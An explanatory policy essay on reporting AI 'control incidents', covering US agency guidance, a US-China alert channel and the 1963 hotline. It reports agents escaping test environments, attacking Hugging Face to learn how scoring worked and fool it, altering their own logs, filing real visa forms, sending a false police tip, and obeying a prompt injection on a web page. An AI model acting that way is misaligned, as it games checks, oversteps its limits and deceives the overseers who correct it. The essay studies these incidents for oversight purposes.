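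The definition doesn't specify how serious an action must be to count as "significant", because NIST, NSA and CISA leave a common severity scale to future work. Until they produce one, a company could report a mishap that another company wouldn't.

The ten practices fall into five stages, which The National Law Review summarises in detail:

| Stage | Practices | Main advice to companies |
|---|---|---|
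| Prepare | 1–2 | Give agents only the access they need, expect them to find security flaws, and rehearse the response |
| Detect | 3–4 | Watch what agents reason, do and send, and keep them away from the monitors and logs |
| Respond | 5–6 | Preserve the evidence, shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from clean copies, then replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it |
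| Report | 8–10 | Tell the affected organisations, the government and, where required, the public |

Most of the advice is ordinary cybersecurity, but some applies only to AI. Companies should have people verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family, since a model from the same family might share the faults of the one under investigation. If an incident happens during training, the company should also avoid teaching the model the wrong lesson. A model that is penalized whenever a monitor catches it escaping might learn to stop escaping, or it might learn to escape undetected.

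The agencies also ask companies to share near-misses voluntarily. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), workshop slides from May, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal notice to a government body. Near-misses suit the continuous exchange because one close call means little until officials can compare it with others, but an attack in progress needs formal notice to someone who can act that day.

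### An agent misled by an outsider

Suppose a company's agent is researching suppliers when it reads a web page where a criminal has hidden an instruction to email him the customer list, and the agent obeys. Security specialists call this a prompt injection. Under the October definition, the criminal instructed the action, so the agencies would not treat the prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. They would also not treat a hidden weakness that someone deliberately planted in a model as the primary cause.

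The exclusion makes sense because an agent that obeys strangers needs better protection against deception, whereas one that breaks out by itself needs tighter limits and perhaps different training. If officials combined the two counts, they couldn't tell whether agents were exceeding their instructions more often or criminals were getting better at tricking them. Incidents involving misled agents can still fall under the older definition of a cybersecurity incident, which includes violations of security policy and so would cover the stolen customer list.

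But responders rarely know the cause at first, and the victim sees the same intrusion in both cases. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. A company could also delay its report while it searched for a misleading web page to blame. Officials could prevent that by asking for the report first and the classification later. NIST may eventually cover the whole range. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering guidance in two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and the other on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

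Agents can also mislead each other. In the attack on Hugging Face in July, about 700 agents joined in after communicating on an improvised message board. If a fellow agent counted as an "adversarial source", many of the 700 would have been acting on instructions, and only the few agents that started the attack would count as part of the incident. The definition refers to "one or more" agents, so it makes more sense to treat the group as a single source and ask whether anyone outside it gave the instructions.

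Incidents involving operator error are harder to classify. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, after a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in an offline simulation and instructed them to attack simulated computers, but the computers they attacked were real. NIST, NSA and CISA include exploiting a human misconfiguration in their examples of control incidents, which suggests that they would count this case. They should, because the victims needed the same help regardless of who made the mistake.

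### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face has the fullest public record of the year's incidents. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives most of the dates. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) adds that OpenAI had earlier missed several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments.

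| Date in 2026 | Event | What an official could have done |
|---|---|---|
| May to early July | OpenAI misses warning signs | With a near-miss report, ask the company to pause its hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, most intensely from 11 July | Help the victim contain them, if it asked |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible | Ask every developer that tests hacking agents to check its logs |
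| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | Ask OpenAI directly whether it was running such tests |
| 19–20 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to evidence against its own agents | Ask for preserved logs and a list of other victims |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | Warn the other victims and check for similar tests elsewhere |
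| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their findings | Revise the official account of what happened |

OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the main attack to find that its own agents were behind it, then told the public within a day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, counts about ten days from the 11 July intrusion to OpenAI's confirmation to Hugging Face.

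The government first heard about the intrusion from the victim, Hugging Face. The company had reported it to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Forlini's account gives no date on which OpenAI told the government. In a letter of 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still asking OpenAI for a briefing.

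Officials had their best opportunity on 16 July, when Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. Few companies were testing agents capable of that, so an official with an up-to-date contact list could have written to all of them that afternoon. OpenAI might then have found the evidence up to four days sooner. Hugging Face had already stopped the attack, so an earlier warning would mainly have helped others. OpenAI (2026) later said its models had also used accounts on four other services.

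OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face was incomplete at best. On 21 July it said that the models had been trying to obtain the solutions to a test. Five weeks later, METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Agents had also altered records of their own actions. An official who repeated OpenAI's first account to a minister would have done little harm in this case, but if a government gave a rival state an explanation and later changed it, the rival could suspect that the first one was a lie.

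### The Medicare portal and the visa forms

Another intrusion by OpenAI's agents reached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that handles the country's public health insurance payments. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. If OpenAI had warned the agency on the first day, officials could have closed the opening, checked which records the agent had seen and looked for other intruders using the same route. After 84 days, some of that might have been impossible. For example, if the agency kept access logs for 60 days, it would have lost its logs of the breach 24 days before the warning.

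How much a notification deadline would have helped depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach. If it discovered the breach on day 80, its monitoring was at fault, and Australia would have learned of it only four days sooner with immediate notice. If OpenAI knew on day 10, a 72-hour deadline would have required it to tell Australia by day 13, 71 days sooner than it did.

In the third case, which involved no break-in, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan,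 2026). Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day. The department processed none of the applications and said that the model had not compromised its systems.

Hoefer thinks this looks like a control incident, and the definition supports him, since the limit to a practice form was at least implicit. The 20 useless applications may not be "significant", but the first was a useful warning. If Anthropic had noticed it in May and told the department, the company would have had at least two months to stop the other 19. A State Department official could have asked Anthropic to block the live site during tests, and warned other agencies that have public forms.

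In a related case with a clearer discovery date, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic detected it 72 days later, in late September, and told the department in early October. Nearly all the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the tip.

| Incident | From event to the developer's discovery | From event to the developer's notice to the victim |
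|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, counted from 11 July | 9 days | About 10 days |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | 84 days |
| Visa form filed in May | Unclear | 130 to 160 days |
| Visa forms filed in August | Unclear | 38 to 68 days |
| False police tip | 72 days | About 11 weeks |

Other companies have had similar delays. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. It counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, roughly half of which reached an outside party. Its author puts the true number above 80 by his own tally, but he sells security services, which gives him a reason to count generously.

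A legal deadline would have shortened few of the delays in the table. A 2022 US law will generally require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the rule that puts it into effect was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The 72 hours start when an organisation reasonably believes an incident has occurred. OpenAI would therefore have met the deadline in the Hugging Face case, because it went public a day after finding the evidence, and the 72 days before Anthropic noticed the police tip wouldn't have counted towards the deadline.

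A deadline that starts at discovery can give a company a reason not to look hard for problems. To shorten the longest delays, governments would also have to set monitoring standards, such as a maximum time for reviewing what an agent did on the live internet. The October practices recommend thorough monitoring, but companies don't have to follow them.

### An obligation without a penalty

On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. Aydogan, citing Axios, reports that the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The statement included no penalties or means of enforcement. Six days later, the task force put Emil Michael of the Pentagon in charge of designing a way for companies to report incidents.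 The next day, three federal agencies published their practices, which are expressly voluntary.

A company that wanted to comply would have trouble knowing what to do. "Immediately" could mean after the event, after the first suspicious alert or after the company is sure. For the police tip, at least 72 days separate the event from the point when the company was sure. The task force also covers more kinds of incident than NIST, NSA and CISA do. Hoefer notes that it includes hacks and jailbreaks, in which a person makes the model misbehave, while the agencies concentrate on agents that exceed their limits by themselves.

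A task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one. To punish a company that stayed silent, the government would need a statute, a contract or a power it holds for another purpose. It does have such powers, and developers will remember the export controls on Claude Fable 5. State law is more specific but narrower. California requires developers to report the most serious kinds of incident within 15 days of discovering them, but incomplete visa forms probably wouldn't qualify.

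The voluntary practices may also gain some legal force. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company has behaved reasonably. A company that ignored them and then harmed someone would have to explain why it had ignored them. The National Law Review also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

How well a reporting obligation works without a penalty depends on how likely a hidden incident is to be exposed. Suppose admitting an incident does a company 2 units of harm through bad publicity, and hiding one does 8 units if it comes out. The company is better off hiding the incident if the chance of exposure is below 25%. The attack on Hugging Face was already public, so OpenAI had little hope of hiding its part for long. The visa forms had gone months without publicity, yet Anthropic reported them, which is evidence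 that companies sometimes disclose more than narrow self-interest requires. But a rule has to work for the least candid developer too. A fine that raised the harm from exposure to 40 units would make hiding an incident worthwhile only if the chance of exposure was below 5%.

Penalties also make people careful about what they write down. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. GovAI, a think tank, recommends extending reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early candour. One model is American aviation, where pilots have been able to report close calls confidentially to NASA since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. AI companies could have similar protection when they promptly report near-misses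 and accidents, and face heavy penalties for incidents that they discovered and hid.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

If an AI agent from California broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide whether the US government had sent it, and none of these American arrangements would help. After their summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session due in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed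 forces.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the channel before the summit, described it again in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said they had agreed to establish a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but did not say it was working yet. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

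Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times (2026) reported that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Its account mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the opening of the channel, so it is unclear whether the November session took place. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China had objected.

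### The hotline of 1963

People have compared the planned channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the leaders took hours to send and translate, and the Soviet government broadcast its final offer on the radio to save time. The following June, the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August 1963. It was a pair of teleprinter lines rather than a telephone, and the text messages gave each side time to translate and think, and left a record. The agreement specified the equipment and the cable route, and operators at both ends tested the line continually.

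The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Soviet officers watching those aircraft might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. Governments would use an AI channel in the same way, to explain that an alarming movement has an innocent cause.

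The lack of a definition matters more in the US–China agreement than it did in the 1963 agreement, which never defined an emergency either. Leaders in Washington and Moscow knew when they were in a nuclear crisis, and they controlled the weapons. An AI incident begins inside a company. Somebody there has to recognise it and persuade an official to tell a foreign government, and both of them need to know what qualifies.

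The speed of the line matters much less than it did in 1963. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese platform on 11 July, the American government could not have learned anything from the company until about 20 July, however good its connection to Beijing was. China's government would have heard from the victim. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have given operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a major cyber incident. Beijing could therefore have had more than a week to form its own theory before Washington had any information to share.

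### Agreeing on what to report, and who answers

In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be the contact on each side. The American definition of a control incident doesn't answer the first question well, because it depends on why the agent acted. If criminals misled an American agent into entering a Chinese hospital's network, the intrusion would not fit the definition's primary kind of control incident, but Beijing would still want to know that Washington had not ordered it.

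A better model is the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. This covered events whose cause nobody yet understood. An AI version could require a government to notify the other whenever it learns that an AI system operating from its territory has, without its order, entered the other country's government, military or critical infrastructure networks. The two sides wouldn't need to agree on what an agent is or whether it was misled.

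The two governments could list a few things that need not be reported. Neither will report its own spying, for example, so a rule requiring this would fail immediately. Consumer fraud and offensive chatbots should probably be excluded too, because staff who received hundreds of trivial alerts would learn to ignore them.

Those staff need authority as well as a telephone number. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001, Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for many hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Working lines existed in both cases, but nobody on the Chinese side was willing or authorised to answer.

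On the American side, responsibility is split among three officials. Bessent negotiated the channel, Clayton runs the task force, and Michael is designing the system through which companies report. Unless one of them has a duty officer who receives the companies' reports and can alert Beijing at night, a warning could wait in one department while another drafted a denial. With the planned military line, both governments would also need to know beforehand which line to use if, for example, an agent disabled computers at a naval port. Otherwise, they might send contradictory messages.

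### Making "this was not deliberate" believable

The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A government that had ordered the attack would send the same assurance. In the earlier example of a port during a naval stand-off, a rival attack was 20 times as likely as a stray agent, so the probability that the rival was responsible was about 95%. Suppose an innocent government always denies involvement and a guilty one denies it 90% of the time. A denial then lowers the odds that the rival was responsible from 20:1 to 18:1, and the probability is still about 95%.

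A denial is more convincing when it includes something a guilty government would rarely offer. Suppose the sender names the company, explains how to remove the agent and hands over its detailed logs, and a guilty government would do all this only 5% of the time. The odds of a deliberate attack then fall to 1 to 1. If the sender also says when the agent will stop, and it does, the probability of a deliberate attack falls to about 9%, assuming a guilty government that had taken the earlier steps would take this one only 10% of the time.

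These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the sender has to give something up. Logs would show a rival how an American model gets into networks, so intelligence services and the company would both object to sharing them. The sender could start with less sensitive information, such as the addresses the agent was using and the accounts it had taken over, which the recipient could check against its own records. The recipient should also be suspicious of the agent's own logs, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack altered records of what they had done.

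Companies could also prepare by depositing a sealed description of each dangerous test with an independent body before the test began. If something went wrong, the body could confirm that the test had existed before the incident. A government could still use a real test as cover, but a false story would be harder to invent at short notice. Outside investigators can add credibility later. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, but their report appeared 44 days after the attack ended, far too late for a government deciding whether to retaliate. Beijing also might not trust two American organisations.

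The first message should therefore contain only what the sender can vouch for: that an agent from its territory is involved, that the government did not order the agent's actions, and what the government is doing to stop them. Any account of the motive should come later. If Washington had told Beijing on 21 July that its agents were only trying to get the answers to a test, METR's different conclusion in August would have given Chinese officials a reason to doubt the rest of the message.

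### Why admit it to a rival?

If a state admits to an AI incident, its rival could publicise it to embarrass that state, demand compensation, or study the method and use it. The rival could also mount its own operation and blame a stray AI agent. A government that expects this will say nothing, so the channel between the two states will carry only routine messages.

The main reason for restraint is that a government which exploits one warning may not get another. Beijing therefore has a stake in treating American admissions carefully, because most publicly known incidents involve American companies, and Chinese networks could be among the next victims. China may also need the same courtesy in return, since Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has already broken out of a testing environment in Britain. But the incentive weakens in a crisis. A government that expects war soon cares little about later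 warnings, and it may gain a lot by presenting an accident as aggression.

Governments can partly deal with this by using the channel to report small incidents in calm periods. If each side has sent a dozen minor alerts over two years and found that the other kept them private, it has some reason to trust the other with the next one. The two governments could also agree that sending an alert is not an admission of legal liability, and that neither will publish one for, say, 30 days. Nobody could enforce these promises, but a breach would be easy to recognise.

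The strongest objection is that the channel could make deception easier. A state that wanted to test a rival's defences could send an agent, watch the response, and then apologise and call it an accident. If the rival accepted the apology, it would have let an attack go unpunished. This risk is a reason to judge apologies by the evidence that comes with them and to count how often they arrive. A country that has four supposed accidents a year in the same rival's power grid is either attacking it or failing to control its own companies. But the risk doesn't justify doing without a channel, because a state can make false excuses just as easily through an ambassador.

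Companies also influence this, because they hold most of the information. If a developer reports an intrusion to Washington, the government may pass its admission, and perhaps its logs, to Beijing, where the developer's competitors could learn from them. If the reporting system that Michael is designing doesn't specify what the government may share with a foreign state, a cautious company will leave out the details that would make a denial believable.
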